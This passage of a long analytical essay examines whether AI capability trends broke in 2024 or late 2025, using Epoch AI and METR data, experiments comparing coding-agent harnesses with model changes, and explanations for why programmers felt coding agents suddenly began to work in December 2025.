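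The three measures that sped up are also not fully independent evidence of a break. The ECI and the mathematics index share several tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR's tasks and the mathematics index each cover a narrow field, and Ho and colleagues think the ECI's benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning too. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers, and says it would like to add benchmarks from other fields.

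The result for WeirdML V2 complicates this explanation, because a program can check those answers too. Models write code to classify data, and their score is the accuracy of the classifications. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual restrictions explain the result. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If this is right, faster progress requires both answers that a program can check and training on something similar.

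Epoch AI also gives a simpler explanation, which is that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. This makes the old pace hard to estimate and a real break hard to detect. The WeirdML V2 result is a good reason not to assume that every ability sped up, but it is weak evidence that the ability it tests didn't.

### Looking for a separate break for agents

None of the three analyses tested for a separate break when agents arrived. The trend line for reasoning models is straight through 2025, and that group includes the models behind the coding agents that impressed Karpathy and Willison. The analyses could have missed a bend at the end of the year, especially on tests where a model only answers questions.

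Epoch AI has looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores, where a separate ability to act as an agent might appear. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then an uncorrelated sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark counted positively towards it, so it works much like the ECI.

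The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, released between June 2024 and May 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was among the five lowest. The component therefore seems to reflect differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's priorities rather than a change over time. However, Epoch AI did not fit a trend over time to it, and the analysis was too early to include most of the models that followed.

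The essay also discusses why a single number works so well. There may be one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on every kind of task at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. If the second explanation is right, the break of 2024 would mean that companies had found a faster way to improve many separate skills, and skills that nobody worked on could have kept improving at their old pace.

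Later analyses have looked for a break within one company, Anthropic. It measures its models on a version of the ECI that includes internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic placed a break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the pace increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company put the break. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to advances by human researchers rather than to help from AI.

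In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist disputes that this marks the start of the agent stage, although it coincides with the model that convinced Willison. nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break to a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, and says Anthropic caught up through its own speed-up of about the same size in late 2025. If both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the industry had one kind of break at two different times.

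Epoch AI's public scores partly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, then by 7.6 points in five weeks with o1-mini. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best. Anthropic's scores then rose at under 9 points a year until September 2025, and at about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The faster pace therefore began more than half a year after the jump. These dates fit a delayed speed-up, but benchmark scores can't show whether reinforcement learning or something else caused it.

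According to *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam argued on similar grounds that Claude Mythos Preview had broken Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, though the researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful.

For the industry overall, the September data show at most a small change. The frontier rose by 13.9 points a year from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, and by 16.9 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. The two rates would be equal if Claude Fable 5's true score were 1.7 points lower, which is within its 90% interval, since that extends 3 points below the estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but a single record score isn't enough to tell a jump from a change of pace.

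## Coding agents in 2025 and the software around the model

OpenAI gave agents their own level and Mollick counts them as his fourth leap, but none of Epoch AI's analyses tested for a separate break in the trend when agents arrived. Coding agents are a good place to look for one because a program can check their work. Researchers can also change either the model or the harness (the software around the model) while keeping the other fixed, which gives better evidence about causes than a trend line does.

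### One bug fix, step by step

A language model only writes text, so a coding agent needs a harness to carry out the actions that the model asks for. Suppose a program crashes when it tries to average an empty list, and a user asks the agent to fix it. The harness sends the model this request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The work might then go like this:

1. The model asks to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which reports a division by zero in a file called stats.py.
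2. The model asks to read stats.py, and the harness returns its contents.
3. The model writes an edit that makes the average of an empty list zero, and the harness changes the file.
4. The model asks for the tests again. The crash has gone, but a different test fails, because the monthly report should show a dash when there is no data and now shows a zero.
5. The model revises its edit and asks for the tests once more. They all pass.
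6. The model writes a short message to the user and asks for no tool, so the harness ends the loop.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, not when the tests pass, so a model that wrongly treats the job as finished will stop too early. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding harnesses by their source code, calls who drives the loop arguably the most fundamental difference between them. In some tools the user points to the relevant files, but in the example above the model has to find them.

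Each call to the model sends the whole record again, including every earlier command and its output. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more on average, then over $n$ calls the model takes in

$$nP + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With the invented values $P = 10{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}000$, 50 calls use 1.7 million tokens and 100 calls use almost 6 million. Developers avoid much of this cost through caching, which reuses the computation for text that the model has already processed. As Bolin explains, this works only if the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. If a setting changes halfway through a job, Codex therefore usually adds a message at the end of the record instead of editing an earlier one.

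### When the record gets too long

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. In the example, a window of 200,000 tokens would fill after about 190 calls. Problems can start earlier because models recall details less accurately as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

Many harnesses deal with this through compaction, which replaces the record with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. For the bug fix, a summary might note that an empty list should produce a dash and that one test still fails, but leave out the text of the original error. A detail that seems unimportant at that point can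 matter later, so Anthropic advises developers to tune the summaries on complicated jobs.

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back after a summary. Or it can hand a side task, such as searching a large codebase, to a second agent with an empty context window. The second agent may use tens of thousands of tokens but returns a report of only 1,000 to 2,000.

Compaction makes very long jobs possible, but it may matter less on shorter ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that never shortens its record. With one mid-sized model, 11 of 45 attempts at difficult bug fixes ended because the context window was full. But two harnesses that compact the record failed most of the same tasks, so the window mainly filled up when the model was already failing.

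### An old loop and newer models

The agent loop is slightly older than ChatGPT. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up. In spring 2023, the open-source program AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a similar loop and let it set its own subtasks, but users soon found that it tended to get stuck. SWE-agent, from 2024, gave models commands designed for viewing and editing code.

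Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) called it extremely powerful for coding assistance because it could change files, run the tests and try again. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the first releases of four competitors: OpenAI's Codex in April, the independent OpenCode in May, Google's Gemini CLI in June and Alibaba's Qwen Code in August. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Programmers associate these two models with the change at the end of the year.

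If the loop was three years old by then, something else must explain why it had started to work. Part of the answer is that small errors compound over many steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 37% to 90%. Real agents can recover from errors that a failed test reveals, but only if the model responds sensibly. METR found that GPT-4 often kept repeating failed actions while o1 seldom did, which suggests that reasoning models were much better suited to the old loop.

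Developers had also begun to train models for this kind of work, whereas ReAct had relied on prompting models trained mostly on text. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) says the model was built on a reasoning model trained on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics and research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) adds that the training included writing and reviewing proposed changes to real software. GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max was the first model OpenAI had trained to keep working across compactions, so that one job could run to millions of tokens.

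These changes didn't produce a visible jump in METR's measurements. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours and 17 minutes three months earlier, and METR called the improvement on-trend.

Benchmark scores from that month are harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Verified, the most quoted test, which consists of 500 real bug reports, Willison listed 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of a single unchanged agent on this benchmark differed by up to six points, so those three scores are effectively tied, and the test had become a poor way to compare the leading agents. The same models differed more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers a wider range of command-line work, scoring 54.2%, 42.8%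 and 58.1%.

### Swapping the harness and keeping the model

In February 2026, METR tested whether polished products such as Claude Code and Codex made agents good, as many users assumed. It compared them with two plain harnesses on its own tasks. ReAct, here a basic version of the loop, has the model take one action at a time and look at the result. Triframe has the model suggest several possible actions, rate them and carry out only the best. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

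Neither product had a significant advantage. METR drew many random samples from its data and recalculated the time horizons for each. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Claude Code's runs might have needed more tokens, so METR repeated them with four times the token budget, but the horizon barely changed. One weakness is that METR tested GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI had adapted for its own harness. But in the separate evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the Codex harness did worse still, with an estimated horizon of under an hour, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks.

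Liu and Han ran a larger experiment in autumn 2026, with seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated many runs with nothing changed, which most earlier studies hadn't done. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may fix a bug in one run and fail in the next, even in the same harness. A difference between two harnesses means little unless it is bigger than the difference between repeated runs of the same setup.

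This table gives the number of tasks that four of the models passed, out of 45 that would take a person at least an hour. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result of a separate run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
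| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

Changing the model matters far more here than changing the harness. Across all seven models, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code, which has many more tools and much longer instructions.

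One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of easier tasks. OpenCode limited the length of each response and didn't prompt the model to continue when it hit the limit, and nearly all of the attempts that ended this way failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another exception, did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, so the effect of a harness on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

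In the most direct test of progress in harnesses, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in an old version of Claude Code, released on 1 September 2025. It passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in a release about a year newer. With only 45 tasks, the experiment could easily miss an improvement of ten percentage points, but it does show that a 2026 model can do very well in a 2025 harness.

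Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, by running the same Qwen model on 50 bug fixes twice with each release. The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend (a rank correlation with release order of 0.21, $p = 0.23$). One of the earliest releases had the best score. The tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

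The developers may still have made progress that the study didn't detect. They may have designed later releases for newer models than the one in the study. Each task also had a ten-minute limit, which could have hurt the later releases because they took 18% more turns. A slow improvement of a few points would also be hard to detect among such large swings. Still, if the harness had been driving rapid progress, the study should have found a clearer improvement.

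### Two experiments with large differences

The strongest opposing evidence comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, compares Claude Code with the team's own harness, CORE-Agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
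|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 seems worse than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but far better in Claude Code, so results in one harness don't predict results in the other. The later figure of 95% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code came from correcting grading errors, not from a further effect of the harness.

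The team offered two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. The table doesn't show which is right. The older Sonnet 4 also did 14 points better in Claude Code, which is some evidence against the first explanation. But the benchmark has only about 40 tasks, so the results for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 could be largely chance, though the 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 almost certainly isn't.

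METR tested the same model in the same product and found no advantage over ReAct. If Claude Code were exceptionally good for Opus 4.5, it should have beaten METR's harness too, so the simplest explanation is that CORE-Agent was unusually bad for this model, although the two sets of tasks also differ. Liu and Han cite a similar failure from a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, in which one harness, using the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A badly fitting harness can waste most of a model's ability, but these results don't show that a good harness can add as much.

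*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) also found large differences on general tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Starace registered the predictions before running the tests, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results. The study compared ReAct with two harnesses that plan first. In one, the model takes the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn. In the other, it writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

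The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. It scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, the gap was only 6 points.

Two features of the design make the 28-point gap hard to apply to coding agents. First, ReAct had different tools from the other two harnesses, including a web browser instead of a search tool. Those two harnesses, which both made the model plan and shared the same tools, increased Opus's odds of success by factors of 3.3 and 3.6 in Starace's statistical model, so the tools could account for much of the gap. Second, Starace switched off reasoning for every model to save money, contrary to the registered plan. The planning harnesses therefore prompted the models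 to do planning that a reasoning model would normally do unprompted.

Results from Liu and Han fit this. When they switched off reasoning in a Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but didn't fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. Harness design may therefore have mattered more before models learned to plan and check their own work. Starace reports that in an earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from 2024, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot.

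Starace's results don't support a general rule that stronger models need less help, however. On the easier tasks, the gap between harnesses shrank from 25 points for the smallest Claude model to 3 for the largest. On the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest model the most sensitive. [These figures again leave out the interrupted attempts.]

### Training a model for one harness

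Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. *DCAS* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on recorded coding sessions. Every fine-tuned model's scores varied more between harnesses than any base model's did, so the fine-tuning had created the dependence.

*CoTrace* (2026) gives an example of how much an unfamiliar harness can lower a model's score. In mini-SWE-agent, a base model solved 34.7% of a set of bug-fixing tasks, but only 24.7% after supervised training on coding sessions. The trained model solved 35.0% in a harness that the researchers had developed alongside it. It ended 155 attempts in mini-SWE-agent without producing any change to the code, compared with 64 in the researchers' harness. Much of the drop in mini-SWE-agent therefore came from failing to finish the job in the form the harness required, rather than from a loss of ability.

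This makes the tuning explanation for CORE-Bench plausible, but dependence on a particular harness isn't inevitable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's performance held up across several harnesses with different instructions and tools. Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well in all three harnesses that Liu and Han tried, including two from other developers. Training a model with its harness also doesn't seem to guarantee an advantage, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did badly in Codex on METR's tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work.

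Better harnesses can still raise scores. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that automatically improved a harness using the results of earlier attempts. The new harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 7.3 points. It also helped in all five other setups tested, though the gain was only 2.3 points, or about two tasks out of 89, in the two that used the same model at other reasoning settings. Some gains don't carry over to other tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that one automatically improved harness did better on the tasks used to develop it but worse on a separate benchmark. The TransHarness method is meant to avoid this, and its improvements did transfer to strong models in mature harnesses.

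### The effect on cost

Harnesses often differ more in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, but one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

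The factor of 40 is probably too high. With one of the models, Goose reported 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of tasks in an average of 18 turns. That works out at

$$\frac{28{,}142 \times 0.48}{18} \approx 750$$

tokens a turn. Since each turn normally sends the instructions and the whole record again, 750 is implausibly few. Goose may have left much of the repeated text out of its count, while the totals for the other two harnesses include it. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

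Liu and Han's figures are more comparable because they priced each model's tokens from a single price list. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But a harness with a shorter prompt isn't always cheaper. With another model, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens of any harness because its record of earlier steps kept growing.

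### Agents as a stage of their own

Most of the progress in coding agents probably came from better models rather than better harnesses. The agent loop was not new, a year of updates to Claude Code made no detectable difference to Opus 5's success rate, and the strongest models do about as well with a command line as with a full product. The agent models of late 2025 came from the same line of development as the reasoning models before them, as OpenAI says of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

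Limited evidence suggests, though, that agents owe more to the way reasoning models are trained than to long reasoning before each answer. The September 2025 release of Claude Code doesn't turn on extended thinking by default, so Opus 5 wrote no separate reasoning in that test, yet it still passed 34 of 45 tasks. It produced about a quarter as much text as in the newer release and cost less than half as much. In a coding loop, error messages and test results may partly replace the long chain of thought that a model uses on a mathematics problem. The evidence is thin because it comes from one run, and another model, HY4-Preview, passed 18 tasks with thinking switched off, compared with 23 with it on.

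Training for agents also included practice on whole sequences of actions, with tools and real consequences. Silver and Sutton would count this as an important change, but it is uncertain how much ability it adds. In *CoTrace*, reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised the share of bugs a model fixed in the mini-SWE-agent harness only from 34.7% to 36.7%. Commercial developers train far larger models on far more tasks. A fair test would compare one of those models before and after this training, in the same harness.

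On present evidence, agents seem to extend the technical change that began with o1 from answers to actions, rather than mark a third break of the same kind. That conclusion would change if harnesses proved decisive on jobs that last for days, where an agent has to keep working through many rounds of compaction. Most of the experiments here used tasks that take a person a few hours at most.

The case for treating agents as a separate stage is much stronger when they are considered as a change in the product. The experiments measure what happens when nobody intervenes, whereas people who use Claude Code or Codex often check the work as it proceeds. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present to respond. A harness that makes it easy to correct a plan or approve a command can help a programmer a great deal without raising any of these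 scores. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 code changes that five coding agents proposed to public projects within six months.

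## Why December 2025 looked like a sudden change

Some prominent programmers remember the end of 2025 as when coding agents began to work, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizons show a jump then. Andrej Karpathy's account is the most useful because he gave his opinion of agents shortly before and after the change.

### From 20% to 80% in a few weeks

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work" and that people should expect a decade of agents rather than a year. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports his complaints that agents had no functioning memory, weren't multimodal enough, and couldn't reliably handle complex tasks on a computer. In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents. By December, agents were writing about 80% of it. He called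 this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming.

In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said the change had not been gradual and attributed it to the models' higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity.

He also mentioned "a number of asterisks". According to The Decoder, he found that the models still acted on wrong assumptions without checking them, rarely asked for clarification, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. His advice to anyone working on code that matters was to "watch them like a hawk".

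Willison gives a similar account. He came to rely on Claude Code only with Claude Opus 4.5, and says OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models made a similar difference to Codex. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said testers could do tasks that had been nearly impossible with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier. A year later, Willison judged that this claim "held up".

These reports come from two enthusiasts, and programmers who noticed no change had less reason to write about it. Karpathy was also judging agents in general in October but only coding agents in February, so the change in how he worked is better evidence than the change in his verdict. But he was already giving agents a fifth of his coding in November, so he must have found them useful for some tasks by then.

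### Claude Opus 4.5 against both trends

The table compares Opus 4.5 with two earlier models. The horizons are METR's estimates, published in January 2026, with 95% intervals. The projection starts from o3 and doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023. The scores and trend values come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, with 90% intervals. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150.

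| Model | Time horizon, minutes | Projected from o3 | Epoch AI score | Epoch AI trend that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 121 (74 to 201) | 121 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) | 145.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 (117 to 480) | 220 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 (170 to 729) | 390 | 150.0 (148.0 to 152.7) | 154.3 |

On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 only matched a model three and a half months older. It was about four points below the trend for record-setting models, and even the top of its interval was below it. The best models were close to the trend. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.1 the week before Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on 11 December, when the trend was at 155.0.

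The time horizon gives a similar result. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 222 days after OpenAI released o3, so the projection is

$$121 \times 2^{222/131} \approx 390 \text{ minutes}$$

The doubling time is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which gives projections from 510 minutes down to 315. Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is near the bottom of that range. Starting from GPT-5 instead gives a projection of about 380 minutes. But starting from Claude Opus 4, which had a horizon of 101 minutes in May, gives only 270, so for someone who had been using Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5's horizon was somewhat longer than the trend predicted.

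These horizons predate METR's correction of March 2026. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the old fitting method penalized steep curves, which made the strongest models' horizons too long. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 20%, the largest reduction, it would be 256 minutes. The correction also makes the trend slightly less steep, so the projection would fall too, but it does not support the idea of a jump.

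Success at a higher standard of reliability improved even less. The December 2025 announcement *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gave Opus 4.5 the longest 50% horizon yet published, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The 80% figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because occasional failures on very easy tasks can lower them sharply. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

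Each company's models improved less steadily than the frontier, the industry's best score at any given time. OpenAI's main model scored 150.0 in August and 149.6 in mid-November. Then GPT-5.2 reached 153.3 on 11 December, a gain of 3.7 points in four weeks after three months without any. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 3.0 points above Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier, while the frontier's usual pace would have added 2.2 points in that time. Customers of both companies therefore got a noticeable improvement within three weeks of each other, even though the frontier kept rising at its usual pace.

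### How a small improvement can reverse a habit

A steady fall in errors can have a sudden effect on long tasks. In a task of 50 independent steps that must all succeed, reducing the error rate per step from 2% to 1% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 61%. The higher success rate alone doesn't explain why someone would hand most of their work to an agent within a few weeks, because that decision also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

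Suppose a job takes a programmer $h$ minutes by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes $r$ minutes. If the agent fails, which happens with probability $1-p$, the programmer has to do the job by hand after all. Delegating then takes on average

$$r + (1-p)h$$

minutes, which is less than $h$ only if $p > r/h$. The table uses an invented job that takes 60 minutes by hand and 30 minutes to brief and check.

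| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Average time when delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 82 minutes |
| 2% | 36% | 68 minutes |
| 1% | 61% | 54 minutes |
| 0.5% | 78% | 43 minutes |

The error rate halves from each row to the next, so progress would look steady if every halving took the same time. But a programmer saves time by doing every such job by hand when the error rate is 2%, and by delegating every one when it is 1%. Delegating breaks even at a success rate of 50%, or about 1.4% errors per step. An improvement from 1.5% to 1.3% therefore reverses the decision, although it raises the success rate only from 47% to 52% and saves about three minutes a job.

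Karpathy's switch from 20% to 80% could therefore have followed a modest improvement in the models, if much of his work was close to break-even. The size of the change in his habits is weak evidence of how much the models improved. His own account fits this explanation, since he said the main effect was that he could take on projects that hadn't been worth the effort before, rather than that he worked faster.

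The calculation ignores that real agents correct some of their mistakes and that their failures tend to cluster in particular jobs, which makes the rise in success less steep. It also treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a programmer can often repair it. The example shows that what Karpathy described could have happened without a leap in ability, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Bottlenecks and the December holidays

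Another explanation comes from Mollick, who argued that same December that fixing one weak point can open up whole categories of work, though he was mostly writing about images and office work. He called such a weak point a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. In Mollick's example, models had been able to summarize sources well for over a year, but they had to build presentation slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, a model could produce a whole slide as a picture.

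A small remaining weakness can also stop AI from finishing a job it otherwise does very well. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable support, reproduced and updated twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would normally take about twelve years of labour. It was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

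Coding agents may have been limited mainly by their ability to stay on course during long tasks. A model that knows a programming language thoroughly is still a poor agent if it loses track of the task after an hour. Karpathy spoke of a "threshold of coherence", and said the models' intelligence suddenly felt well ahead of the tools, integrations and working practices around them. People would be likely to notice those other limits if one bottleneck had just been removed.

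However, it is easy to identify a bottleneck after the fact. Karpathy had named memory as one of the faults in October, and in December Mollick still called it a weak spot with "very little improvement". Perhaps coding agents didn't need true memory, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, could continue a job from a summary of its earlier work. If so, the lack of true memory wasn't holding coding back, and nobody could have used Karpathy's list to predict the change.

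The timing probably also made the change look sudden. Willison recalls that many programmers, including him, spent the December holidays trying out the new tools and were ready to use them for their actual work by January. Anyone who had given up on Claude Opus 4 in May and came back to Opus 4.5 in December saw the time horizon triple all at once, although seven months of ordinary progress at the 131-day doubling time would account for most of that increase.

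The holidays help explain why so many people changed their minds at the same time, but they don't explain Karpathy's change of mind well, because he was already using agents regularly in November and had no long gap to catch up on.

Three months earlier, in September 2025, Mollick had announced a threshold for a different kind of work. He wrote in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* that AIs had "quietly crossed a threshold" and could do real, economically relevant work. He was responding to an OpenAI test in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI. If each job has its own threshold, we would expect the dates to differ by profession, whereas a single leap in general ability should have been visible in most professions at about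 the same time.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

On this account, agents before late 2025 should have been competent but not quite reliable enough to be worth using. A study that METR published in August 2025 found something close to that. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR then ran the agent's code against tests that the maintainers had written and the agent couldn't see.

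The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that a maintainer couldn't accept any of them without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. One also had an error in its core function that the maintainers' tests hadn't caught.

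METR estimated that the passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task. Users would spend longer on the failed submissions, and they would also have to write instructions and read the code, so they would come close to merely breaking even on time. An earlier METR experiment with experienced developers on the same projects had found that AI tools slowed them down.

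The study also suggests why usefulness might rise abruptly. A change is ready to merge only if its function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality are all acceptable. If a hypothetical agent got each of the five right 60% of the time, independently, only 8% of its changes would be ready. If it got each right 90% of the time, 59% would be. Its score on a benchmark that checks only function would rise from 60% to 90%, but users would see it go from nearly useless to usually right. Willison describes roughly that change with Opus 4.5.

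This evidence is limited, however. Only four of the submissions the researchers read had passed the tests, the repair times are rough estimates, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR also did little to get the best performance out of the model. The main limitation is that the study tested only one model, from February 2025, so it shows that one early agent was below the threshold for demanding projects, but not when or how quickly later agents crossed it.

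### Gradual adoption among engineers

In 2026, OpenAI and academic economists studied how people used Codex, with usage figures covering the months when the change should have happened. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's own engineers adopted Codex gradually. By December 2025, the average engineer there had moved most of their use of OpenAI's products from ChatGPT to Codex.

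The date matches Karpathy's, but the OpenAI figures show a gradual rise that happened to pass the halfway mark in December. An average can rise smoothly even if each engineer switches abruptly, as long as they switch at different times. The figures therefore fit abrupt switches spread over the year better than one improvement that persuaded everyone at once.

The abrupt change at OpenAI came later and in other departments. Buteau reports in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* that legal and recruiting staff went from almost no use of Codex in January 2026 to 20% in early April and 75% a month later. These departments had access to the same models as the engineers, so a threshold that varies by job could explain the delay, as could a change in company policy. The Next Web points out that the study doesn't discuss whether OpenAI encouraged its employees to use Codex, which the company sells.

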